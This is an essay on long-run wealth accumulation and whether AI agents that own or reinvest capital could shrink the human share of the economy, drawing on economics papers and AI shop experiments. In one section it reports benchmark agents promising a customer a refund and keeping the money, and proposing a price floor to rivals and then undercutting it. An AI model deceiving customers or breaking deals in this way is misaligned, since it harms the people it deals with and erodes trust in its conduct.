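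Even so, the families clearly did much worse than they needed to. Cornelius Vanderbilt left his eldest son $100 million in 1877. Arnott and colleagues report that when 120 of his descendants held a reunion in 1973, none was a millionaire. In the foreword to Haghani and White's book, the fund manager Emmanuel Roman recalls suggesting war, taxes, divorce and the crash of 1929 as causes. None held up, and he and Haghani settled on concentrated investments and spending without regard to risk.

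With Richard Dewey, Haghani also tested how well people handle risk, using the 60/40 bet that illustrated Kelly's rule. They gave 61 people with financial or quantitative training $25 each and half an hour to bet, and told them the odds. With sensible stakes, more than 90 percent should have reached the $250 maximum. Only 20 percent did, and over a quarter went bust.

Arnott and colleagues, who are investment managers, estimate that the wealth of the families on the first Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans grew by 5.9 percent a year from 1982 to 2014. An ordinary mix of shares and bonds returned 11 percent a year before tax and spending. They attribute the slower growth to many causes, including fees, taxes, charity, lawsuits, spending and bad investments. They also count division among heirs, which leaves each heir with less but doesn't reduce the family's total wealth.

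Their title overstates the result. Other figures in the paper imply that the American economy grew by about 5.5 percent a year over this period, so the families of 1982 roughly kept pace with it. They lost ground mainly to newcomers, and by 2014 new fortunes made up 61 percent of the wealth on the list. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, found that this turnover slowed between 1985 and 2020, although they warn that the slowdown may only reflect the list becoming more reliable.

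| Fund or group | Growth per year it could have had | Actual growth per year | Main drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thellusson's trust, 1797–1856 | 6% (enough for the lowest forecast) | under 0.9% | Fees and low returns |
| Boston's Franklin fund, first century | 5% | 4.5% | Poor lending |
| Boston's Franklin fund, second century | 10% (American shares) | 4.1% | Cautious investment |
| American university endowments, recent rates | 7.7% | 2.8% before gifts | Spending |
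| Richest American families of 1982 | 11% | 5.9% | Spending, gifts, taxes and investment mistakes |

Theft and war are missing from the last column partly because all these cases come from Britain and the United States, where property has been unusually safe. Even in England, monasteries accumulated land for centuries before Henry VIII seized it in the 1530s.

### How the three explanations fare

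Impatient heirs could explain the fate of the Vanderbilt fortune, but not that of Franklin's Boston fund in its second century, when no heir was free to spend the money. Poor planning is a better explanation there. Franklin assumed that apprentices would still be setting up workshops in 1990, and his trustees settled for safe, low returns.

Slow learning is harder to tell apart from poor planning, since both predict that old trusts would do badly. But if Hanson is right that cultures are still learning, newer institutions should do better, and in investment they have. An endowment that earns 7.7 percent has solved the investment problem that Franklin's trustees could not. It still doesn't take over the economy, because the people it serves want the money now.

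The three explanations leave out law. Thellusson and Holdeen were willing to wait, but legislators and judges objected to the waiting itself. Most past accumulators were failing anyway, so law can't be the main reason they stayed small, but it could matter more once one succeeds.

### Hanson's prediction

In *Long Views Are Coming*, the second post, Hanson predicted that actors who take a long view will eventually dominate, though he gave no date. Foragers planned little further than the end of a hunt, farmers learned to plan for a year, and modern organizations plan a few years ahead. He argued that competition, if it continues, should eventually produce actors that can plan over very long periods and will outcompete the rest.

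He welcomed the prospect. He thought the world's biggest problem was that nobody powerful cares much about the distant future, so people tolerate avoidable risks of extinction. Progress would not need global agreement, because each nation or firm gains by learning to plan further ahead.

Hanson first proposed better incentives for long-term planners, who can retire before a fifty-year plan goes wrong, whereas a failed five-year plan can wreck a career. He suggested prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, as one way to hold them to account. If humans still wouldn't take long views, slow-running ems could make the long-term decisions. Failing that, he would release some organizations from tight human control and let selection favor those that grow their assets best. He admitted that creating powerful entities with preferences unlike those of living people "gives me pause", but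 feared that ruling them out would mean neglecting the future forever.

The last proposal doesn't quite achieve what Hanson wanted. Selection for asset growth produces organizations that are good at growing assets. They would pay to prevent a catastrophe only if it threatened their own holdings enough to justify the cost. A small fund would do better to let others pay, so only an owner of a large part of the world would have a strong reason to protect it.

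### What an AI manager would change

AI management could remove much of the damage from bad investment. It could charge less than human trustees, keep its bets to a sensible size after a bad year, and find new borrowers when there are no more apprentices to lend to. But low-fee index funds already offer most of this. An endowment that earns 7.7 percent a year and spends 4.9 percent grows by 2.8 percent. An extra percentage point of return would raise that growth to 3.8 percent, while spending nothing would raise it to 7.7 percent.

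Having an AI manage a fortune would not end spending if people could still demand the money. A family could overrule its AI adviser, and a university would still have students to support. An AI trustee would make a large difference only if its instructions forbade withdrawals and nobody could change them, which is what Franklin, Thellusson and Holdeen wanted from human trustees. Software might follow such instructions more faithfully than people do, and it would have no heirs to divide the fortune.

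Better management would not help a fund resist an army, a tax or a court order. It could even make legal trouble more likely, since a fund that compounds successfully attracts attention. Parliament acted against trusts like Thellusson's only three years after his death, because of how large they were forecast to grow.

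## What AI-run firms and agents can own, earn and reinvest (2019 to 2026)

The AI agents in the running example hold their own wealth, unlike an AI trustee, which would manage someone else's. Standard economics has no place for such agents because it treats people as having wants and machines as things people buy. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a set of lecture slides, the University of Virginia economist Korinek (2019) proposed describing people and machines in the same terms. Both absorb part of the economy's output. Economists call this consumption when people do it and investment when machines do, a distinction Korinek considered human-centred.

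A Darden School of Business article with the same title compares people with machines, since both use resources, such as food or electricity, to maintain themselves and grow, and both contribute labour. Suppose a worker and a server each earn £100 a day and need £40 for upkeep. The worker can save the other £60 or spend it on things like holidays. The server needs nothing beyond its upkeep, so unless somebody withdraws the £60, all of it can go into more servers. Korinek also argued that a machine-only economy is feasible, with machines producing everything that machines need.

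In 2019, Korinek gave technology firms like Google and Facebook as examples of such agents. Tech companies had spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, and by Korinek's estimate this part of the economy had grown at double-digit rates for a decade while the human part almost stagnated. But Google's shareholders are people and pension funds, so its growing wealth also belongs to them. Korinek set aside legal ideas such as property to see where resources go. His framework can show that machines absorb more and more resources, but not who could sell the machines and spend the money.

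### Who owns what an AI agent earns

Luna, an AI agent, operates a shop in San Francisco but does not legally own it, although it told Sherwood News that it owns and operates the business. The founders of Andon Labs, the start-up behind the shop, signed a three-year lease and gave Luna a company credit card, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't own a shop, a bank balance or shares. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that even human ownership depends on official records of who people are. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. AI agents have no comparable system of identity and registration.

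Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to fill the gap. The law could require every agent to have a registered human or company that answers for what it does. This is awkward when the instruction is as vague as "go make $1 million", because courts rarely hold people liable for what they couldn't foresee or prevent. Alternatively, the law could make agents legal persons, as it did with corporations. Agents could then sue and be sued, but they would need assets in their own names for courts to seize. Lawmakers could therefore end up letting AI agents own property just so that people harmed by the agents get paid.

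Until then, an AI can control assets it doesn't own. A company's owners can let an AI make every decision, though they can still take the profits or replace it. A trust could go further by requiring a human trustee to follow the AI's advice and reinvest everything. But an AI without legal personality couldn't go to court if the trustee ignored it, and a judge might strike down the trust's terms, as happened with Holdeen's trusts.

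Cryptocurrency comes closest to letting software hold money itself. Anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, and the payment network doesn't check whether the holder is human. Software with the key controls the money in practice, but it can easily lose that control. Whoever runs its server can probably copy the key, and the software couldn't sue a thief.

Most AI agents that handle money handle their users' money. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as software that pursues goals on behalf of the people or firms that deploy it. If a shopping agent finds a sofa for £100 less, its user is £100 richer and the agent gains nothing. Millions of such agents could do most of the world's shopping without owning any money. An agent that kept the £100 and bought more computing with it would be an autonomous economic agent, and only agents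 of this kind could reduce the human share of the economy by saving. Luna's shop is in between, because its takings can pay for new stock but belong to Andon Labs.

### Shops run by AI

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested whether one of Anthropic's Claude models could run a small business. In *Project Vend*, the model, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and acted as its wholesaler.

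The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It later announced an end to discount codes, but brought them back within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too accommodating.

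Newer models and better tools had largely eliminated weeks of losses by the time of Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped much less. The chief executive approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

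Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Hadfield and Koh expect the same problem across the economy if many firms use copies of one agent.

Claudius also depended on people throughout. It had no access to a payment system, so a human had to approve every purchase, and staff had to step in when customers tricked it. A version in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom did worse. According to Futurism, it started with $1,000 and went broke after buying items that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

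Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the experiment grew to include shops and cafés within about a year. Luna's shop opened in April 2026 with $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna hired staff, but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After five months, $60,000 was left, and sales were far below what Andon Labs paid to run the model. If the shop keeps losing $8,000 a month, the money will run out in less than eight months, long before the lease ends.

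Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona manages, has had similar trouble. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-time setup costs. By November, those costs no longer explained the café's trouble. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*).

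In Korinek's terms, neither agent earns its own upkeep, so neither has anything to reinvest. Neither experiment included a similar shop with a human manager, so we can't tell whether a person would have done better. A café with ten sales a day would probably fail under any manager, and a human one would also want a salary.

People also still do much of the managing. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. One of Luna's clerks said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, with an AI that had a checklist.

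### A simulated year of trading

AI agents make much more money in simulations. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and pay daily fees, and some suppliers try to cheat it. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* lists scores of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a later test, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on a shared simulated street and finished with an average of $11,182 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). That figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier scores because rivals' prices affected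 it.

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent's instructions also mention a cost of $100 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), and that a run uses 60 to 100 million tokens. An agent that paid this price would have to earn $6,000 to $10,000 a year before it made any profit. An agent that got the same results with half as many tokens would have $3,000 to $5,000 more to reinvest, so competition between agents that pay for their own computing would favour those that get the same results for less money.

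Some of the profit came from unethical behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, reasoning that every dollar counts. Before the August contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. If investors gave more money to the agents with the highest balances, they would reward this behaviour along with good management. Nobody allocates money this way in the benchmark, and profit from one run never becomes capital for the next.

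### An economy of prompts

The experiment in *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to selection, because an agent's earnings determine whether it survives and whether it has descendants. All the agents use the same language model, whose internal settings never change. They differ in their prompts, the written instructions that tell each agent when to act and what to do.

The agents solve tasks together by buying the right to act. At each step, every agent whose instructions fit the situation enters an auction with a fixed bid. The highest bidder acts, and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. If $b_t$ is the winning bid at step $t$ and $r_t$ is any reward that the step earns, the wealth of the current winner and of the previous one change as follows:

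$$W_t \leftarrow W_t - b_t + r_t, \qquad W_{t-1} \leftarrow W_{t-1} + b_t$$

Suppose a planner bids 3, a calculator bids 4 and a checker bids 6, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 3 to the system and receives 4 from the calculator, gaining 1. The calculator receives 6 from the checker, gaining 2. The checker collects the reward, gaining 4. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 6 while the other two still gain. But a checker that keeps buying bad work goes bankrupt, and then nobody pays the calculator.

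After each task, every agent pays rent, which works like an upkeep charge. If the rent is 1, the checker needs a correct answer at least 70 percent of the time to break even. The system removes agents whose wealth falls below zero and replaces them with slightly altered versions of the richest agents and corrected versions of failed ones. A new agent bids just above its rivals the first time it can act, so it gets to act at least once.

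Qi and colleagues tried this on five kinds of task. They limited most of the agents, for example to very short answers or a single tool, and compared the resulting economies with unrestricted agents or rival systems.

| Task | Economy of limited agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9%, one unrestricted agent |
| Questions about company filings answered | 52.5% on average, 65.0% in the best run | 45.0%, one unrestricted agent |
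| Open-ended science questions answered | 8.5% on average, 20.0% in the best run | 1.8% on average, 5.0% in the best run, a rival self-improving system |
| Chip efficiency (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, one unrestricted agent |
| Cost of moving data between cloud servers (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 in the best attempt | 930, a rival evolutionary system |

The headline result in mathematics comes from the best run. On average, the economy did worse than the unrestricted agent. But the mathematics agents started at 15.9 percent, so selection improved them a great deal even in an average run.

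On the questions about company filings, average accuracy was 52.5 percent under the full rules. It fell to 48.0 percent without auctions, to 33.5 percent without altered copies of rich agents, and to 26.0 percent without corrected versions of bankrupt ones, so correcting bankrupt agents mattered at least as much as copying rich ones.

No single type of agent took over. When Qi and colleagues added a generalist with access to every tool, it multiplied briefly and then shrank back to one agent, while each type of tool specialist grew to between five and eight agents. Similarly, in Blume and Easley's model, two firms both survive if each makes a good that the other can't.

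Wealth in this economy doesn't compound, though. A rich agent cannot raise its bid, earn interest, buy computing power or consume. Its wealth only protects it from bankruptcy and makes it more likely to have descendants. The experiment shows selection for earning, but it can't show whether heavy reinvestors would win, because no agent decides how much to reinvest.

### Do AI agents have a patience of their own?

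Hadfield and Koh cite 2025 experiments by Mazeika and colleagues in which language models chose much as economics textbooks say people should, including when the choices involved risk or delay. This may be partly because the models' training data includes such textbooks. Hadfield and Koh also cite 2025 work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that challenges the idea that models have stable preferences. Hadfield and Koh conclude that there is too little evidence to treat AI agents as if they were humans.

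Unstable preferences would not necessarily stop selection. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility acts as if its discount factor were 0.99 in half of its decisions and 0.97 in the other half, depending on how someone words the question. If it always earns the same return, its wealth grows about as fast as that of an agent with a steady 0.98, so it would still lose share to an agent with a steady 0.99. Selection would stop only if all agents had the same average discount factor, or if the averages kept changing.

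An AI agent's instructions probably affect how much it reinvests more than any patience measured by a questionnaire. A vending agent told only to maximize its balance has no reason to pay anything out, even if it would choose $50 today over $60 next month in a survey.

Users also have reasons to make their agents patient. In a standard bargaining model, two sides take turns making offers, and both lose from delay. If both have a discount factor of 0.97 per round, the side that makes the first offer gets about 51 percent of the gains. If that side bargains through an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, it gets about 76 percent. Hadfield and Koh warn that when everyone can choose an agent's preferences in this way, the result may be a race to the bottom that destroys some of the gains from trade. The agent's patience applies only to bargaining, so its user can still spend the proceeds immediately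 instead of reinvesting them.

### Variation, inheritance and growth

AI agents differ in their models, prompts, tools and goals, so selection has plenty of variation to act on. Inheritance is more complicated, because developers keep replacing the software. Claudius began as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and moved to Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 before the end of 2025. Anthropic also rewrote its instructions, though the shop kept its customers. A disposition to save would survive such changes only if the developer or owner wanted to keep it.

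Some AI-run businesses have also grown more than others, but through outside capital rather than what the agents saved. Anthropic opened branches of Claudius's shop in New York and London because employees there wanted them, even though the business still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular items. Luna's shop stays open because its founders gave it $100,000.

None of these businesses has an agent that keeps its profits and uses them to pay for more copies of itself. The agents lack profits and ownership more than they lack technology. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that gives agents access to banking, email, telephones and computers so they can run other people's organizations. An agent that made a profit there might be able to rent more computing power and expand, but the organization's owner could still empty the account.

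## How full automation would let the highest savers pull away (2025 and 2026)

As long as people can empty their AI agents' accounts, selection for reinvestment acts on the human owners. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* considers the extreme case, in which machines can do all the necessary work but people and human states still own everything. It concludes that Piketty, who predicted ever-growing inequality, was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

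### Why accumulation has corrected itself

How fast the return falls as capital accumulates depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, which measures how readily firms swap machines for workers. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using half a percent more machines per worker, $\sigma$ is 0.5. Let $R$ be what a unit of capital earns in a year, $w$ the wage and $c$ a constant. In the standard model, capital's income relative to labour's is then

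$$\frac{RK}{wL} = c\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{1-1/\sigma}$$

When $\sigma$ is 0.5, adding 10 percent more capital per worker lowers this ratio by about 9 percent. When $\sigma$ is 2, it raises the ratio by about 5 percent. Economists call capital and labour *gross complements* if $\sigma$ is below one and *gross substitutes* if it is above one. Trammell and Patel compare complements to water in a desert. The owners of a few oases earn a lot, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that they earn less in total than before.

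They give several reasons to think that $\sigma$ has been below one. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40 percent, as one would expect if capital and labour are each of little use without the other. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that the two are not easy to substitute for each other. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, whereas if a hundred workers and a thousand robots did the same job, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better. Finally, if capital could already multiply without workers, every better machine would permanently raise the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady.

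Piketty inferred a high $\sigma$ from Britain and France, where capital was scarcer in the mid-twentieth century and also earned a smaller share of income. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, objected that this inference assumes a constant price of capital, but rising prices were the main reason the ratio of capital to income grew. Semieniuk (2017), in *Piketty's Elasticity of Substitution*, likewise argued that Piketty had measured wealth, which rises with house prices even if no houses are built, instead of capital.

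Trammell and Patel make Piketty sound more committed to easy substitution than he was. In a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, he said a $\sigma$ slightly above one could explain recent decades, but he found other causes more plausible, such as weaker unions and competition between countries for investment. His forecast still depends on easy substitution, because, as the economist Devesh Raval points out, slower growth raises capital's share in Piketty's model only if $\sigma$ is above one.

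A low $\sigma$ in the past doesn't rule out a high one later. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, cited in another *Afternoon Must-Read* (2014), noted that Rognlie's objection fails if capital's share of income rises because new technology makes capital cheaper.

### After the correction stops

Trammell and Patel say people might still work under full automation, perhaps for high wages, but nearly all income would go to owners of capital. Income would then be about as unequal as ownership. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for share ownership. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

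Poorer Americans are also at a disadvantage because of the kind of capital they own. The poorest half hold about half their wealth in real estate, and ordinary houses don't help build or run robots.

Under full automation, differences in saving would widen the wealth gap according to the wealth-share equation, without the forces that slow it today. New founders now take business from old fortunes, and young people build up capital from their wages. If existing owners could buy software that did the work of entrepreneurs, new founders would no longer take business from them, and wages would be too small a part of income to slow the widening. A family that spent half its capital in one year and then saved like everyone else would permanently have half its former share of wealth.

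The rich may also earn higher returns, because some of the fastest-growing firms are open only to large private investors. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. But when Trammell discussed the essay on Patel's podcast in June 2026, he expected it to become easier for ordinary people to invest in the whole economy.

### Who would inherit the earth

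Trammell and Patel expect four traits to determine who ends up with the wealth: starting rich, being patient or at least saving a lot, investing roughly as Kelly's gambler would, and being willing and able to commit to saving and investing this way.

A head start alone doesn't last if a rival's wealth grows faster. A rival whose wealth grows 9 percentage points a year faster closes a 1,000-fold gap in 77 years. But starting wealth has a lasting effect if the rich earn higher returns, because a poorer rival's wealth may then never grow faster. Trammell and Patel therefore advise people who want a large share but don't yet have one to take unusual risks. Most will lose their money, but they have no other hope of catching up. Anyone who succeeds should then save almost everything, invest more carefully and restrict what their heirs can do with the wealth.

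Birth rates would matter less than they do today, when a family's income depends largely on how many of its members work. Suppose two families start equally rich and reinvest the same fraction of their returns, but one doubles in size every generation while the other stays the same. They remain equally rich, but after five generations each member of the growing family has only 1/32 as much wealth as each member of the other. In Stefanski and Trew's model, patience spread because patient people had more children, whereas a patient owner in an automated economy could gain a larger share of wealth without having children. If governments capped inequality, large families could again have the advantage.

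The economist Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, doubted on the podcast that many people would save so much. He argued that people mostly want wealth for comfort and admiration, and that past tycoons eventually spent theirs on things like libraries. Patel answered that a few exceptions would be enough, because their wealth would grow fastest, and cited Mark Zuckerberg as someone who keeps most of his fortune in Meta shares. Patel applied the same reasoning to firms that use AI, saying that those that always want more of something like computing power would come to dominate. Imas thought most people's preferences don't work this way, but had no answer to the case in which a few exceptions hold most of the wealth.

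### States that save more

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods make their underused workers more productive. Full automation would remove this advantage, and each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. Oil and minerals might help a few countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own much of the developing world's resources. On the podcast, Trammell advised poor countries to start investing in the global economy now, through state funds or subsidies for their citizens' investments.

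A state's investment rate would also affect its growth much more than it does today. Suppose capital never wears out, and one state invests 60 percent of its output while an otherwise identical state invests 25 percent. If labour is a bottleneck and a third of income goes to capital, the first state's output never becomes more than about 55 percent higher. In an AK economy where capital yields a fifth of its value each year, the first state grows by 12 percent a year and the second by 5 percent, so after 31 years the first produces nine times as much. A government that could force its citizens to consume less would therefore have an advantage it lacks today.

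States could also grow by attracting other people's capital. Suppose investors have equal amounts in two countries and begin putting all their returns into one of them. That country would have twice as much of their capital as the other after about eight years at a 5 percent return, or after about five months at a 100 percent return. Trammell and Patel warn that the country that attracts the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined and become strong enough to threaten anyone who imposed sanctions on it. But foreigners would still own the factories, so unless the country seized them, its output would grow faster than its citizens' wealth.

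In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers how a state might pull ahead without saving a larger fraction of its output. If output can buy more AI labour, which produces more output, bigger economies may grow faster:

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

Here $Y_0$ is initial output and $k$ is a constant. Suppose a country with 60 percent of world output at first grows by 6 percent a year, and the rest of the world, trading as one bloc, by 4 percent. After 15 years the country has 86 percent. (The formula gives infinite output soon afterwards, so it can hold only for a while.)

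The United States produces 25 percent of world output, so it would lose this race to a bloc of all other countries, but Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise its share above half. He gives more weight to the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI would be most useful when directing workers and machines abroad, so the new robots might be made in German factories. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself, which would mean stopping its own companies from making profitable sales.

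### Where accumulation might stop

Capital's share of income could rise a long way without reaching 100 percent. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that even when $\sigma$ is above one, capital grows without limit only if the next machine always earns enough to cover depreciation and reward savers for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder because new AI hardware makes last year's obsolete. If hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers require a 3 percent return, each new machine has to earn 33 percent of its price a year, however many already exist. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 percent of income.

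This would preserve wages but wouldn't stop capital from concentrating. Albrecht's model assumes that all savers are equally patient. If some are more patient than others, accumulation stops at Becker's steady state, and everyone except the most patient household lives on the remaining 20 or 30 percent of income.

### Demand for people

Ben Thompson expects people to keep finding work because other people will want them. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he notes that farming employed 81 percent of Americans in 1810 and employs about 1 percent now, and that people then could not have imagined the work that replaced it. He thinks people will still want human lovers, entertainers and artists, however good the machines are. He argues that even if everyone's material wants were met, it would still matter who owned the robots because people compare themselves with others. But if that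 envy survives automation, he reasons, the desire for human company should survive too.

Imas has some evidence for this preference. In an experiment with real payments, people offered much more for an art print by a person than for one by AI. They offered much less for the human print when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies didn't affect their offers for the AI print. The premium seems to depend partly on a personal connection, which is hard to mass-produce.

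Selection could also shrink the market for human services relative to the economy. Suppose ordinary owners spend 40 percent of their capital income on these services and the heaviest savers spend nothing on them. As the ordinary owners' share of wealth falls from 99 percent to 1 percent, this spending falls from about 40 percent of all capital income to 0.4 percent. The spending could still grow a great deal in absolute terms, as human consumption does in the running example.

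Trammell also expects machines to offer new things to buy. A medieval Mongolian economist, not foreseeing new goods, might have predicted that people would get enough horses and yogurt and spend the rest of their money on singers. But Trammell accepts that labour could keep a large share if people tire of machine-made goods quickly enough. Anyone saving to buy human services would then earn a much lower return on robots. For example, if someone's robots multiply tenfold but the price of each falls by 90 percent, they can't afford any more ballet than before.

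### Saving before automation arrives

People who expect capital to replace their wages have a reason to save now. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to replace all human labour at an uncertain date. Each household will then receive a share of the AI workers, and their wages, according to its wealth $k_i$ relative to the average $K$:

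$$l_i = \frac{(k_i/K)^{\lambda}}{\int_0^1 (k_j/K)^{\lambda}\,dj}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, all households get the same number of AI workers. If $\lambda$ is 1, a household with twice as much wealth as another gets twice as many, and if $\lambda$ is 4, it gets 16 times as many. Maresca took the likely arrival dates from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and from the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose forecasts put more weight on the near future than Cotra's.

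| $\lambda$ | One-year interest rate, Cotra's dates | One-year interest rate, Metaculus dates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Interest rates rise because anyone who lends money gives up capital that would have brought them AI workers. Households at first save about 80 percent of output, even though returns on capital fall as the stock grows. Since they all start equal and save equally, none gains a larger share. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma because households would all be better off if they agreed to save less.

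Critics objected that the saving isn't wasted if it pays for data centres and brings useful AI sooner. Maresca's model excludes this possibility because it fixes both the number of AI workers and the forecasts of when they will arrive. Maresca found the criticism reasonable but thought the race for position probably matters too. The 80 percent saving rate is extreme, as Maresca admits, and ordinary households probably don't share the forecasters' expectations. Because the model's households are identical, it can explain why they would rush to save but not which of them would end up ahead.

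### Premises about ownership

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but thinks they left the least plausible premises unstated. These are that humans keep most of the capital and go on investing sensibly when machines can outthink them, and that everyone respects property rights, even over whole galaxies. Thompson similarly finds it odd that such capable AI would remain under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025.

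Mowshowitz isn't sure that inequality would be a problem if all this held. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He also reports the economist Tom Holden's objection that inequality in consumption matters, not inequality in wealth. The two can differ greatly. If one group reinvests 95 percent of its capital income and another 50 percent, the first consumes less than the second until it owns about 91 percent of all wealth. But Mowshowitz worries that great wealth gives its owners political power, which they can use without consuming much.

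He particularly doubts that humans would remain the main owners. The best returns would go to AIs instructed to seek them. If the law let AIs own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all the capital, even if everyone respected human property. If it didn't, AIs would find it very hard to do business.

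## The human share when AI agents own and reinvest capital

Mowshowitz's forecast concerns AIs that own capital themselves, which is one of at least three possible patterns:

- Humans own the AI agents and everything the agents earn.
- AI agents own capital of their own, beside human owners.
- Humans own the capital in law, but AI agents control it in fact.

### Humans own the agents

When humans own an AI agent, its reinvestment is human saving. Suppose a woman owns a delivery company whose AI manager makes a profit of £100,000 and spends £95,000 of it on more vans. She has saved £95,000, and can sell the company next year if she wants the money. The human share stays at 100 percent however much such agents reinvest, and selection only shifts ownership among humans.

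Good AI advice could make those owners' returns more equal. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that wealth shares would then freeze, because everyone would have about equally good investment advisers, so every fortune would grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel also expect people with the same budget to get equally good advice, but people who earn equal returns can still save at different rates.

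Luck could also make some owners richer than others. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* describes a scenario in which everyone tells the same powerful AI to earn as much as possible. The agents that make the luckiest early choices grow into conglomerates, which never become too big to manage because an agent can copy itself to run each new business. Even unlucky investors earn a return, and people still own the conglomerates.

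### Spending a fraction or a fixed sum

If AI agents own capital beside humans, the human share depends on how human consumption changes as people get richer. In the running example people consume a fixed fraction of their capital income, so their share falls towards zero. Now suppose they consume a fixed sum $c$ each year. If they earn a return $r$, their wealth $W$ follows

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = rW - c, \qquad W(t) = \frac{c}{r} + \left(W(0) - \frac{c}{r}\right)e^{rt}$$

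An owner with capital $c/r$ earns just enough return to cover their consumption. Owners with more keep getting richer, and owners with less eventually run out.

At a return of 20 percent and consumption of 5 units a year, the dividing line between growing richer and running out is 25 units. If people start with 99 units, the returns on 25 pay for their consumption forever, and the other 74 compound at the full 20 percent. In the long run, consumption reduces their wealth by as much as starting with 25 fewer units would. People who start with 20 units earn 4 in the first year, spend 5, and run out after about 8 years.

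If AI agents start with 1 unit and reinvest everything, the human share falls from 99 percent to 98.7 percent and stays there. If the agents reinvest only 95 percent, as in the running example, their share peaks at about 1.2 percent and then shrinks towards zero. This is because after about nine years, the 5 units that humans don't reinvest are less than a twentieth of human income, so humans reinvest a larger fraction than the agents do.

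Few people would keep consuming the same amount as they became thousands of times richer. If consumption starts at $c$ and grows at a rate $g$, below the return $r$, the capital needed to pay for it forever is $c/(r-g)$. The table shows what happens when people start with 99 units of capital and AI agents start with 1 unit and reinvest everything.

| Human consumption in the first year | Its growth per year | Capital needed to pay for it forever | Human share in the long run |
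|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | none | 25 units | 98.7% |
| 5 units | 10% | 50 units | 98% |
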